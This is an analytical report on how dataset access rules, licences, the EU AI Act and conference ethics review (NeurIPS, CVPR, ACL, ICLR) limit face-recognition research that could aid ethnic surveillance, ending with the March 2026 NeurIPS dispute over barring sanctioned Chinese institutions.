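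The protection depends on how strictly the creators check applicants. Harvey found that Hikvision, Huawei, SenseTime, Europol, the Turkish police and the chief executive of Clearview AI, an American company that sells face recognition to police, had asked to download MegaFace. Harvey also cites *New York Times* reporting that Megvii downloaded it. These names are public because the University of Washington, which released MegaFace, kept records that a reporter obtained under a freedom of information law. So even a request form that turns nobody away has some value, because outsiders may later learn who wanted the data.

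The condition "academic purposes only" is also weaker than it sounds. Police colleges and military universities can meet it, and Chinese military academies were among the users of the datasets withdrawn in 2019. Restricting access to UFPR-PEs may give little protection, because Diano and colleagues assembled it from public videos and official records. Someone they turned down could collect much of the same material, though it would take a lot of work.

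### Licences that limit use

A licence could allow bias testing and prohibit ethnicity classification. It would be little burden to honest users, apart from some uncertainty about what the terms mean, but it would deter only people who think they might be caught and sued.

MegaFace's history suggests that few people worry about licence terms. Harvey checked the licences of its 3.3 million photographs and found that 69 percent prohibited commercial use and all required credit to the photographer. The dataset credited no one, and face recognition companies advertised their scores on it. Whether that use was legally commercial is disputed, but the missing credit clearly breached the licences.

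Creators usually can't enforce a licence. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who had built datasets meant to be fair. Participants said they could not track who used their data or how. They could search for academic papers that cited a dataset, but papers often cite one only for its idea. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* recommends licences written for machine learning, since ordinary ones may not effectively restrict commercial training. Better wording would help in court, but the creator would still have to find the user.

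Most licences on photographs also protect the photographer, when the people who need protection here are those in the pictures. Kärkkäinen and Joo used only Flickr photographs whose licences allowed commercial use. That respects the photographers, but the people pictured had no say, and a surveillance company can use the dataset with less legal risk than MegaFace would carry.

### Testing without a download

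In hosted testing, the owner of the photographs keeps them. Developers send in their software, and the owner runs it and returns the scores for each group. The US standards agency NIST tests commercial face recognition this way. The developers never receive the labels, so they can't train an ethnicity classifier on them. Of these methods, only hosted testing prevents such training without relying on anyone's promise.

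Restricted release doesn't prevent a surveillance company from using benchmark scores to make its face recognition more accurate for a minority. A company like AnyVision, whose systems monitor Palestinians, would have good reason to take part in the benchmark. It could also use a good score to win police contracts, much as other companies advertised their MegaFace results.

With hosted testing, honest users lose the chance to see why a program fails. Diano and colleagues had the images and could sort them by difficulty, so they could show that poor image quality mattered. An outside researcher who receives only a score for each group can't do that unless the host has thought of the same question. Someone also has to pay for the host's staff and computers. Some of the curators Zhao and colleagues interviewed considered open access part of what makes a dataset fair, so they might object to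 hosted testing in principle.

The people in the photographs may still not have agreed to how their images are used. *Benchmark Data Repositories* notes that a dataset from NIST's tests includes pictures from a US archive of Mexican visa applications. The applicants probably did not expect companies to test software with their pictures.

### Collecting faces with consent

Sony AI's FHIBE dataset, released in 2025, contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Participants consented, could withdraw later and described their own ancestry. Sony's terms allow others to use the pictures to test for bias, but largely prohibit training models on them.

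As in the Dalian case, the volunteers' consent does not protect other members of the same group. Sony's restriction on training is meant to protect them from a classifier trained on the volunteers' faces, but it has the same enforcement problem as any other licence.

FHIBE's small size may offer some protection. Measuring an error rate of about 5 percent to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 comparisons per group. Training a classifier from scratch takes far more data, and the training set BUPT-Balancedface has more than 100 times as many images as FHIBE. Creators could therefore release a dataset that is large enough for a useful test but too small to train a good classifier from scratch. The protection is only partial, because engineers can start from pretrained models.

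The main difficulty with consent-based datasets is finding volunteers. Curators told Zhao and colleagues that it was hard to recruit people in very small regions, that some collectors would need smartphones, and that a bad translation could undermine consent. Small persecuted minorities may be especially hard to include. Nobody could safely ask Uyghurs in Xinjiang to volunteer, so such a dataset is likely to leave them out, and testers couldn't use it to measure how often software misidentifies them.

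### Synthetic faces

Synthetic faces avoid much of the consent problem, and the best of them train face recognition models slightly better than a well-known dataset of real faces. *Beyond Real Faces* reports accuracy on standard tests of 95.67 percent with the best synthetic dataset and 94.70 percent with the real one. But the two best synthetic datasets are not public. The best public one reached 93.52 percent, so honest users who choose it over the real faces lose about one percentage point of accuracy.

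Synthetic faces are less suitable for measuring bias. *Beyond Real Faces* describes synthetic tests as less reliable than established tests on real photographs. A curator interviewed by Zhao and colleagues doubted that generated data could fix a gap in a dataset, because they still reflect "the same underlying data distribution". If the generator was trained on few Tibetan faces, the Tibetan faces it produces may not look much like real ones, and a program could pass a test on them but fail on real Tibetan faces.

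Synthetic faces don't prevent ethnicity classification either. Developers value them partly because they make it possible to control a dataset's ethnic balance. But a program that can generate faces of a chosen ethnicity can also supply labelled examples for a classifier, so replacing real faces with synthetic ones could make labelled data easier to get.

### The ban in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits using "biometric categorisation systems that categorise individually natural persons based on their biometric data" to work out their race, political opinions, religion or certain other traits. It also prohibits placing such systems on the market or putting them into service for that purpose. For example, a shop in Paris could not use a camera that labels each customer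 by race.

The article mentions race but not ethnic origin, whereas EU data protection law covers both. A supplier would probably fail if it argued that "Uyghur" is an ethnicity and not a race, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, include ethnicity in an example of individual categorisation. The example is software that estimates people's age, gender and ethnicity from their bodies in order to count them. The Future of Privacy Forum instead treats such counting as outside the ban. The Commission's reading carries more weight, although only a court can settle the question.

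The guidelines leave a wider gap for physical traits, since they do not treat systems that sort people by skin or eye colour as banned. In many European cities, sorting people by skin colour would come close to sorting them by race. The Future of Privacy Forum raises a similar concern about systems that do not explicitly use a sensitive trait but produce much the same result. Systems that categorise people by sensitive traits but fall outside the ban are classed as high-risk and face stricter rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed many of those rules to 2027 and 2028.

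### Exceptions for datasets, police and research

Article 5(1)(g) does not cover "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets". The Commission explains that developers may need such labels to make sure a dataset represents every group. This exception appears to allow someone to label faces as Kärkkäinen and Joo did, provided they obtained the pictures lawfully. A dataset like RFW would have trouble meeting that condition, because Microsoft had gathered its pictures from the web without asking the people in them.

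Article 5(1)(e) separately bans AI systems that scrape faces indiscriminately to build face recognition databases. According to the guidelines, this ban does not apply to image collections for training or testing models if the people are not identified. FairFace seems to meet this description. RFW is a harder case because it groups pictures by person and comes from a dataset of named celebrities.

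The dataset exception ends with the words "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The Commission reads this as covering datasets that the police have lawfully acquired, although the words alone might seem to let police classify passers-by by race. Its example is sorting images of child sexual abuse by features such as age and hair colour to help identify victims. But police might claim that recordings from their own cameras are also a lawfully acquired dataset, and search them by race. They would still have to obey a separate EU directive, which prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as race or ethnic origin. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government might cite those purposes to justify watching a minority.

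The ban largely exempts researchers. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". A European university could therefore train an ethnicity classifier and publish the paper without breaching the ban, although data protection law would still apply to the face images. Posting the model for free would probably not breach the ban either, because the Act defines making a system available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". A company that turned the model into a product for European shops would not be exempt.

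The definitions also refer to supply and use within the EU. The ban therefore doesn't seem to prevent a European company from selling an ethnicity classifier to a police force outside the EU, where the best documented ethnic targeting has taken place.

### The 2026 amendment and public tests

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act. It banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and left the ban on inferring race unchanged. It also deleted Article 10(5), which had allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as race, to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to providers of other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them.

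EU data protection authorities recommended in January that such use still be allowed only when strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and the final text includes that requirement. A company must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must control who has access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

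These conditions would prevent most of the misuse that worries critics of FairFace, but also stop a company that relies on Article 4a from publishing its race-labelled face images as a benchmark. The company could report that its software treats every group equally, but outsiders could not repeat the test on the same images. They would need a public dataset or a hosted test, and the people who run those would have to decide who gets access.

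## Ethics review at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has checked submitted papers for ethical problems since 2020. Its organisers want the checks to educate researchers, while critics of surveillance research want conferences to keep harmful papers out. Published accounts mention six unnamed papers that NeurIPS rejected at least partly on ethical grounds. Other conferences have copied its rules, including some with far more research on faces.

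### From the checklist to the chairs

Authors begin by filling in a checklist, which includes questions on whether the research conforms to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics and whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. A short answer is enough. *ARA* (2026), a paper about automated checks of scientific work, justifies its answer about the Code only by stating that the team had "reviewed and followed" it. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that answering "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harm.

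A paper's technical reviewers can flag it for ethics review. The 2026 form lists eight kinds of major concern, one of which is "Human rights (including surveillance)". Area chairs, who each oversee reviews for a group of papers, can also flag papers.

Flagged papers go to ethics reviewers, who are volunteers from inside and outside the field. Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), their job is to "validate or disprove" the concern and suggest ways to reduce the risk. The authors can reply. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the area chair considers their comments alongside the technical reviews. In extreme cases the program chairs, who run the selection for the whole conference, can reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science is.

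In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says ethics review is not "disciplinary or punitive". When it rejected papers on ethical grounds in the past, it gave their authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. The public sees an ethics review only if NeurIPS accepts the paper and its authors agree to release the review.

Some rejections on ethical grounds probably never enter the statistics. Under the handbook, reviewers who see a clear violation are supposed to report it to the area chair without requesting an ethics review. Reviewers can also vote against a paper on ethical grounds in an ordinary review, since the handbook's example reasons for the lowest score include "unaddressed ethical considerations."

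*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) compares this design with two others, in which ordinary reviewers or area chairs assess the ethics. With a separate committee, only its members need thorough training, and they can include experts in privacy, philosophy and research on human subjects. But the committee sees only what ordinary reviewers flag, and its work can delay decisions.

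### The numbers from 2020 to 2026

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad, and appointed 22 ethics reviewers. The reviewers assessed only the 13 papers that had both an ethics flag and strong technical reviews, according to the program chairs' account quoted in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a computer science blog. The chairs rejected four "because of ethical considerations" and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing the risks more clearly.

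Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues contradict this account in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, writing that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. They seem to be mistaken. The 2020 call for papers, quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, warned that NeurIPS might reject a submission for ethical considerations "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reported four rejections. All 13 papers had strong technical reviews, so ethics most likely decided the four cases, even if the chairs also considered other things.

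In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with the checklist and sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, however weak it was technically. This change explains much of the jump from 13 papers to 265. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the chairs accepted eight papers conditionally, and the authors met all the conditions. The chairs rejected one paper because its authors could not have made the necessary changes before the final version was due.

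| Year | Main-track submissions | Main-track papers flagged | Dataset-track papers flagged | Published outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 reviewed; number flagged not published | Track did not exist | 7 accepted on conditions, 4 rejected |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 10 | 8 accepted on conditions, 1 rejected; 1 dataset paper rejected partly on ethical grounds |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 419 or 362 | 81 or 112 | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditions for 4 dataset papers |
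| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | 107 | None |
| 2025 | 21,575 | Not published | Not published | None |

The two figures for 2022 come from different posts. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) counted 419 papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, 500 in all. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave 362 and 112 for the same year, 474 in all, without explaining the difference. Removing mistaken flags can't fully explain it, because the count for the datasets track went up.

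The choice of count affects how much progress the 2023 figures show. The 2023 ethics chairs were "heartened" that the share of dataset papers flagged had fallen from 25 percent to 11 percent, and believed researchers were taking ethics more seriously. With the earlier count, the share fell from 18 percent to 11 percent. Reviewers may also have become less willing to flag papers, which would produce the same drop.

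NeurIPS published a draft Code of Ethics in 2022 and adopted the code in April 2023. In 2023, reviewers flagged 76 main-track papers for inappropriate applications and impact, the category that had previously covered human rights concerns. That was 19 percent of the main-track papers flagged, though the post gives 21 percent, apparently because it divides by the 2022 total. Reviewers flagged 47 papers in this category in 2022, but they could also flag a paper without choosing a category that year, and 80 papers had none, so it is unclear whether worrying applications became more common.

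NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published how many papers reviewers flagged in 2024, 2025 or 2026. The conference has grown a great deal, and NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 main-track submissions. If reviewers flagged 3.2 percent of those, as in 2023, they would have flagged about 690.

### Two committees, the same 882 papers

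In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees each, to test how consistent its decisions were. The first committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the second flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 882), and the chance of an overlap of three or more would have been about 2 percent. The reviewers were therefore probably responding to something in the papers, although three papers are weak evidence.

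One committee flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22. Only 3 papers received flags from both, so when one committee flagged a paper, the other flagged it only about 13 percent of the time. If every flag was justified and the committees found problems independently, each found about 13 percent of the papers with problems. About 169 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 3) then had problems, and the committees together flagged 42 of them.

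But many flags were not justified. Judging by Bengio and colleagues' figures, both ethics reviewers saw no problem in about 35 percent of the flagged papers that had two ethics reviews. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them, for instance for presenting results badly. If 35 percent of the flags in the experiment were also mistaken, but the three that both committees raised were not, each committee still found only about one in five of the problem papers.

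The ethics reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other. For about a quarter of the flagged papers with two ethics reviews, one reviewer saw an ethical problem and the other didn't.

Late in the 2021 review, the program chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that nobody had flagged, including some on surveillance, some on generating faces or voices, and some that used withdrawn datasets. The chairs did not publish how many they found, but missing such papers is worrying for anyone concerned about ethnic targeting. Perhaps reviewers who work on surveillance saw nothing unusual in the papers about it. In 2022 the ethics chairs searched again, with terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition".

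Such searches take little effort and don't depend on a reviewer's attitude, and Bengio and colleagues recommended making them routine. They would still miss papers that refer to people as "objects", like those Kalluri and colleagues found.

### What the Code allows

The Code of Ethics is stricter about weapons than about ethnicity classification. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. On surveillance, the version of the Code in the 2026 handbook tells researchers to consult local laws before they collect or analyse bulk data. It adds that nobody should use surveillance to predict race, gender, sexuality or any other "protected characteristics", or to endanger anyone's well-being. An earlier version, still on the NeurIPS website, refers more vaguely to "protected categories".

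The rule against predicting race restricts how people use surveillance, and it is unclear how far it restricts research. The Dalian researchers photographed students who posed for them, so they could have argued that their study involved no surveillance. A reviewer could still have objected under another provision, which "strongly" discourages work that could be used to deny people privacy or liberty. That provision does not ban such work, so the chairs would have had to decide.

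Under NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023), authors should replace a harmful application if it is incidental to their paper's contribution, but still mention the possible misuse. The guidelines give the "extreme example" of "replacing ethnicity classification with bird classification". If the contribution can't be separated from the application, reviewers should ask whether its scientific merit outweighs the harm.

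The swap would remove evidence that the method works on ethnic groups, and any trained ethnicity classifier that the authors might have released. It would also stop the paper from presenting such classification as a normal research task. But telling similar bird species apart and telling ethnic groups apart both require attention to small visual differences, so an engineer with labelled faces could use the published method to train an ethnicity classifier. This is the composition problem that Ovadya and Whittlestone described, and the conference's advice could produce it.

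The 2026 handbook also lists penalties for breaching the Code. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication, inform the authors' institutions, share their identities with related conferences and restrict their future participation. It can investigate even after the conference ends. There seems to be no public record of NeurIPS using these powers against a paper on surveillance.

### Withdrawn datasets

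The best documented case of ethics review changing surveillance research concerns the DukeMTMC dataset. In 2020 all four reviewers favoured a paper on re-identification that used it, but ethics reviewers objected that Duke's researchers had filmed students without their consent. According to the decision NeurIPS published, its ethics panel recommended that the dataset "should NOT be used in an accepted NeurIPS paper". The authors had to remove every result based on the Duke data, tell readers that the dataset had been withdrawn, and demonstrate their method on other data. They complied, and NeurIPS published the paper.

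The control worked as intended, but it changed the test data without stopping the method. Other test data were easy to find. *Self-paced Contrastive Learning with Hybrid Memory for Domain Adaptive Object Re-ID* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) highlighted improvements on Market-1501 and MSMT17, the two alternatives that re-identification researchers still use. The decision may have had more effect by advising the authors to acknowledge that surveillance is the typical goal of re-identification systems.

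NeurIPS has since turned this decision into a general rule. In 2022 it added a list of withdrawn datasets for authors and reviewers to check. Under the Code, authors should now avoid any dataset that its creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise it. The 2023 guidelines name DukeMTMC-ReID, the derived dataset that accounted for most of the continued use, so authors can't easily claim that the rule covers only Duke's original video.

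### CVPR and ACL Rolling Review

Researchers who work on faces are more likely to submit to CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, so its rules matter more for ethnic targeting. CVPR adapted its 2022 *Ethics Guidelines* from those of NeurIPS. At that time, flagged papers went to an ombudsperson. They now go to an ethics committee that advises the program chairs, who expect to reject papers on ethical grounds only in exceptional circumstances. CVPR's 2026 guidelines repeat the advice about birds almost word for word. ECCV, another large vision conference, has adapted its guidelines from the same sources.

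CVPR is more lenient than NeurIPS in other ways. In its 2026 reviewer instructions, CVPR admits that its community has put less emphasis on social harm than other AI communities have, and that it has no formal policy "(yet)". Reviewers should give credit for a meaningful discussion of harm, but they can't reject a paper merely because it lacks one.

CVPR's rules on withdrawn datasets also conflict. It tells authors that DukeMTMC-ReID "should not be used in CVPR submissions", but tells reviewers that using a withdrawn dataset is "not in itself grounds for rejection" and calls for close scrutiny. An author who has a good excuse or gets an inattentive reviewer could therefore still publish results from such a dataset. However, CVPR forbids reviewers to demand tests on a withdrawn dataset. This may help more than it seems to, because researchers often keep using the Duke data to compare their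 methods with earlier ones, and an author who stops doing so should not have to fear a reviewer's complaint.

CVPR never publishes its reviews, so outsiders can't check how often anyone flags a paper on face recognition or what happens next.

At NeurIPS in 2022, 115 of the 419 flagged main-track papers had no category marked, and 103 of those turned out to have no apparent ethical issue. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for language technology conferences, has tried to reduce the number of flags submitted without a reason. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) explain in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that reviewers must justify each flag, and that ethics chairs make an initial assessment before assigning a full review. Even so, a "huge majority" of flagged papers had arrived with no reason, or with something like "N/A".

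The guidelines also warn against flagging a paper just because its subject is sensitive. They give the example of a paper on predicting criminality, which may not need a full review if its authors have followed the regulations and described their precautions. This reduces the workload, but it could let through a well-documented paper with an objectionable purpose.

### What authors write about harm

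The 2020 impact statements were meant to make every author think about misuse before reviewers did. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS published in 2020. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10 percent of papers effectively opted out, often by stating that the requirement was "not applicable", which NeurIPS allowed. The opt-out rate was highest among theoretical papers, at 25 percent.

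Statements in computer vision papers averaged 166 words, compared with 340 in language papers. One very long statement, about OpenAI's GPT-3 model, accounts for much of the gap, but the average for language papers is still 223 words without it. Length is a crude measure of thought, since an author can describe a serious risk in two sentences. But vision researchers had at least as much reason as language researchers to discuss surveillance, and they don't seem to have put more work into their statements.

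Once the statement became optional in 2021, most authors left it out. Liu and colleagues found discussions of social impact in 768 papers, or 32.9 percent, and read 231 of these closely. In 14 percent of the 231, the authors mentioned malicious users, who might for example use the work for surveillance. Authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in only 11 percent, and had put one into practice in 2.2 percent. One team working on video wrote that others could use its approach "for a variety of purposes beyond our control".

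That is often true, but it isn't a complete excuse. Although researchers can't control what a police force does with a published method, they can decide whether to release a trained model or which data to demonstrate the method on.

Authors also have little reason to be frank, because a vivid account of possible misuse might put off the reviewers who decide on their paper. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) proposes that authors find and cite existing criticism of work like theirs instead of inventing their own. A re-identification paper could then cite Harvey's investigation of the Duke data, which would be more informative than a general remark about privacy, but authors could still choose the mildest critics.

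### Where the rejected papers went

Nobody outside NeurIPS can trace most of the papers it has flagged and rejected. Liu and colleagues could read ethics reviews for only 50 papers from 2021, because the reviews of another 215 rejected papers were not public.

ICLR, another large machine learning conference, publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) used these records to follow flagged papers after they left the conference. They found 2,498 flagged submissions between 2022 and 2026, with the yearly number rising from 107 to 1,100. Of these, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected, usually with technical objections also counting against them. Nishi and colleagues found later public versions of 446 and compared each with the original to see whether the ethical concern had been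 addressed.

| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 | 49 percent |
| Mainly different wording | 153 | 34 percent |
| Different methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17 percent |

The 17 percent includes authors who obtained consent, removed identifying information, or restricted access to their data. In the other 83 percent, the research itself stayed the same. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions from the next version. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so the next set of reviewers might not notice it.

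These figures somewhat understate the effect of valid criticism, because authors are right to ignore a mistaken flag. If 35 percent of ICLR's flags were mistaken, as at NeurIPS in 2021, and none of those led to changes, authors changed their research in about 26 percent of the remaining cases. The study also can't count authors who gave up a project because of a flag. It found no later version of 1,411 papers, some of which may have appeared under very different titles. The flags covered every kind of ethical concern, so the rate of change may be different for papers on surveillance.

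At least 24 percent of the flagged papers that were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn still came out in some form. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check whether the problem remains. This would make it harder to escape a criticism by changing conferences, but authors could still submit to a journal without such a rule.

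### Education and prevention

Some authors seem to have learned from the process. Bengio and colleagues report that several made significant improvements, and that authors replied to 31 percent of the ethics reviews in 2021. Luccioni and colleagues add that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited NeurIPS as one reason for their internal reviews. Internal reviews could matter more than anything a conference does, because they can happen before researchers collect their data.

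But authors learn little from ethics review if reviewers don't flag their paper. Reviewers flag only about 3 or 4 percent of main-track submissions, and the experiment with two committees suggests that they miss most of the problems. The three ICLR authors Nishi and colleagues interviewed did not describe reviewing as a reason to change the direction of their research, and one compared it to a "coin flip". Three people can't represent the field, but the 83 percent figure is consistent with what they said.

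Ethics review is even weaker as a means of prevention. Of the 265 main-track papers flagged in 2021, nine faced a rejection or a binding condition. If 35 percent of the flags were mistaken, those nine make up about 5 percent of the correctly flagged papers. If reviewers also flag only one problem paper in five, then about 1 percent of papers with ethical problems faced any binding consequence. Most of those problems were minor, and a paper on recognising Uyghurs would presumably meet more resistance than the average flagged paper. But ethics review is not a reliable barrier to such a paper, because it catches one only when the right reviewer happens to read it.

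NeurIPS could reject more papers, but its organisers have been reluctant to. Luccioni and colleagues argued that the aim should be to establish norms about harm and misuse "rather than to impose penalties on authors" for technically relevant research. *The Ethics Board* raises the worry that reviewers might reject papers because they dislike the results or the questions. The chairs have never published their reasons for the four rejections in 2020, which makes that worry hard to dismiss. Publishing a short, anonymous reason for each rejection would help outsiders judge whether the chairs had been fair and show other authors where the limits are.

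Even strict ethics review at NeurIPS could not keep most papers from readers. The conference allows authors to submit papers that are already online as preprints, and they can leave the preprints up if the papers are rejected.

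## The 2026 NeurIPS rule on sanctioned institutions

For four days in March 2026, the rules of NeurIPS appeared to bar researchers at Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and many other Chinese organisations from submitting papers. Unlike ethics review, which examines a paper's content, the rule depended only on the author's employer. The foundation that runs the conference was trying to comply with US sanctions, not to protect Uyghurs, and went further than the law required. Still, the rule would have kept out several companies that supply Chinese police surveillance, including one that had tested a "Uyghur alert". No major machine learning conference seems to have come closer to excluding them.

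### Three US lists

The US government restricts dealings with many foreign organisations, and the restrictions depend on which list an organisation is on. The Commerce Department's Entity List covers exports, and suppliers need a licence to send listed organisations American goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. In October 2019 the department added SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and others to it over the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang.

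The Treasury's main list names "Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons", or SDNs. The Treasury freezes their assets, and Americans may not do business with them or provide them with services. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026) describes the list as mainly for terrorist groups and criminal organisations. It also includes about 873 Chinese entities, according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026). In July 2020 the Treasury added Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau and the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps.

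The Treasury has a separate, much milder list of companies that it links to China's military or surveillance industries. Americans may not trade these companies' publicly listed securities, but may otherwise deal with them.

| List | Some of those named | What it requires of a conference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce: Entity List | SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision, Huawei | Nothing on papers or attendance |
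| Treasury: SDN list | Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau; the Construction Corps | No services, which may include peer review |
| Treasury: Chinese military-industrial companies | Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii, Huawei | Nothing on papers or attendance |

The Entity List had caused a similar dispute in 2019, when the IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the company was listed. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis on a personal blog, the Commerce Department resolved it by clarifying that its export rules do not control peer review.

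The Treasury has given no such answer for SDNs, and no court has ruled on whether reviewing a paper is a "service". The precedents suggest leniency but don't settle the question. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. IEEE journals could therefore keep reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Cuba and Sudan. But that decision was about whole countries, while SDNs are specific people and organisations. In a 2024 settlement, the Treasury accepted that sanctioned people may speak at public conferences under certain conditions, such as receiving no technical assistance. Sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", but *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* points out that this exemption covers finished works, and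 reviewers comment on papers that can still change.

### Four days in March

On March 23, NeurIPS published the handbook for its 2026 conference. NeurIPS said in the handbook that US law prohibited providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, and that it was therefore "unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions". The handbook linked to a government search tool for the names of the institutions.

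Accounts of that tool differ. The Transmitter identifies it as the Treasury's search page, which would have covered SDNs and the milder Treasury lists. WIRED reported that the database included the Entity List and a list of organisations with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The difference matters most for universities, because several Chinese universities are on the Entity List. Either way, the tool covered far more organisations than the law required NeurIPS to turn away. The Wire China found Megvii and CloudWalk in the database.

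On March 25, the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, urged Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do reviewing or other academic work for it. In a statement reproduced in Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026), the CCF demanded that NeurIPS restore every institution's equal right to submit. The CCF said that if NeurIPS did not promptly correct the mistake, it would remove the conference from its list of recommended conferences, which Chinese universities use to judge researchers.

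On March 26, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange. Two Tencent researchers had turned down senior roles at the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to any listed institution, refused to review papers and called the policy "absurd". NeurIPS posted a vague first response on X the same day.

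On March 27, CAST took two measures, set out in its *Statement* (2026). It stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026, and redirected the money to Chinese conferences or to international ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. It also stopped counting NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" in applications for CAST projects. This second measure applied only to CAST's own projects, which made it narrower than some coverage suggested, and CAST would still recognise a paper's influence if a Chinese academic society had evaluated it. The Chinese Association of Automation also asked its members to stay away, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

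NeurIPS apologised the same day. In a notice still on its website at the end of November, NeurIPS (2026) said the link had covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than it had to follow. It blamed miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never intended to restrict participation beyond what the law required.

The new rule, on NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page, bars only Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) and anyone NeurIPS "reasonably believes" to represent or be affiliated with one. NeurIPS now explicitly considers papers from "Non-SDN" institutions, so Huawei can submit again. The correction wrongly attributes the Treasury's sanctions office to the State Department. *Institutional Eligibility* had the same wording in September.

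The new text also describes services to SDNs, including peer review, as "strictly prohibited", although the law appears to be less certain. The foundation has good reason to be cautious, because it faces heavy penalties if it guesses wrong. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least have disclosed whether it had asked the Treasury for a waiver. Others suggested moving the foundation out of the United States, but its American organisers would still have to obey the sanctions themselves. Holding the conference in Sydney made no difference, because the foundation is registered in California.

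### Why NeurIPS gave way so quickly

If the foundation's explanation is true, it would have had to fix the link even without the threat of a boycott, but the threat made the matter urgent. NeurIPS had more than 20,000 reviewers in 2025. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that losing reviewers would have hurt more than losing papers, since the conference can adjust its acceptance rate but can't quickly replace experienced volunteers.

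China's share of the conference is less clear. The same blog attributes 12 to 15 percent of accepted papers to mainland institutions. An analysis cited by The Wire China found that China overtook the United States in papers presented in 2025, with Tsinghua University replacing Google as the top contributor. These findings are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the US share was also below 15 percent. The blog's figure is probably too low, or the two sources count papers differently.

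### What followed

CAST kept its measures after the apology and does not seem to have publicly announced lifting them. The ban on travel money will lapse after the conference, which opens on December 6, but the refusal to count papers could affect their authors for years.

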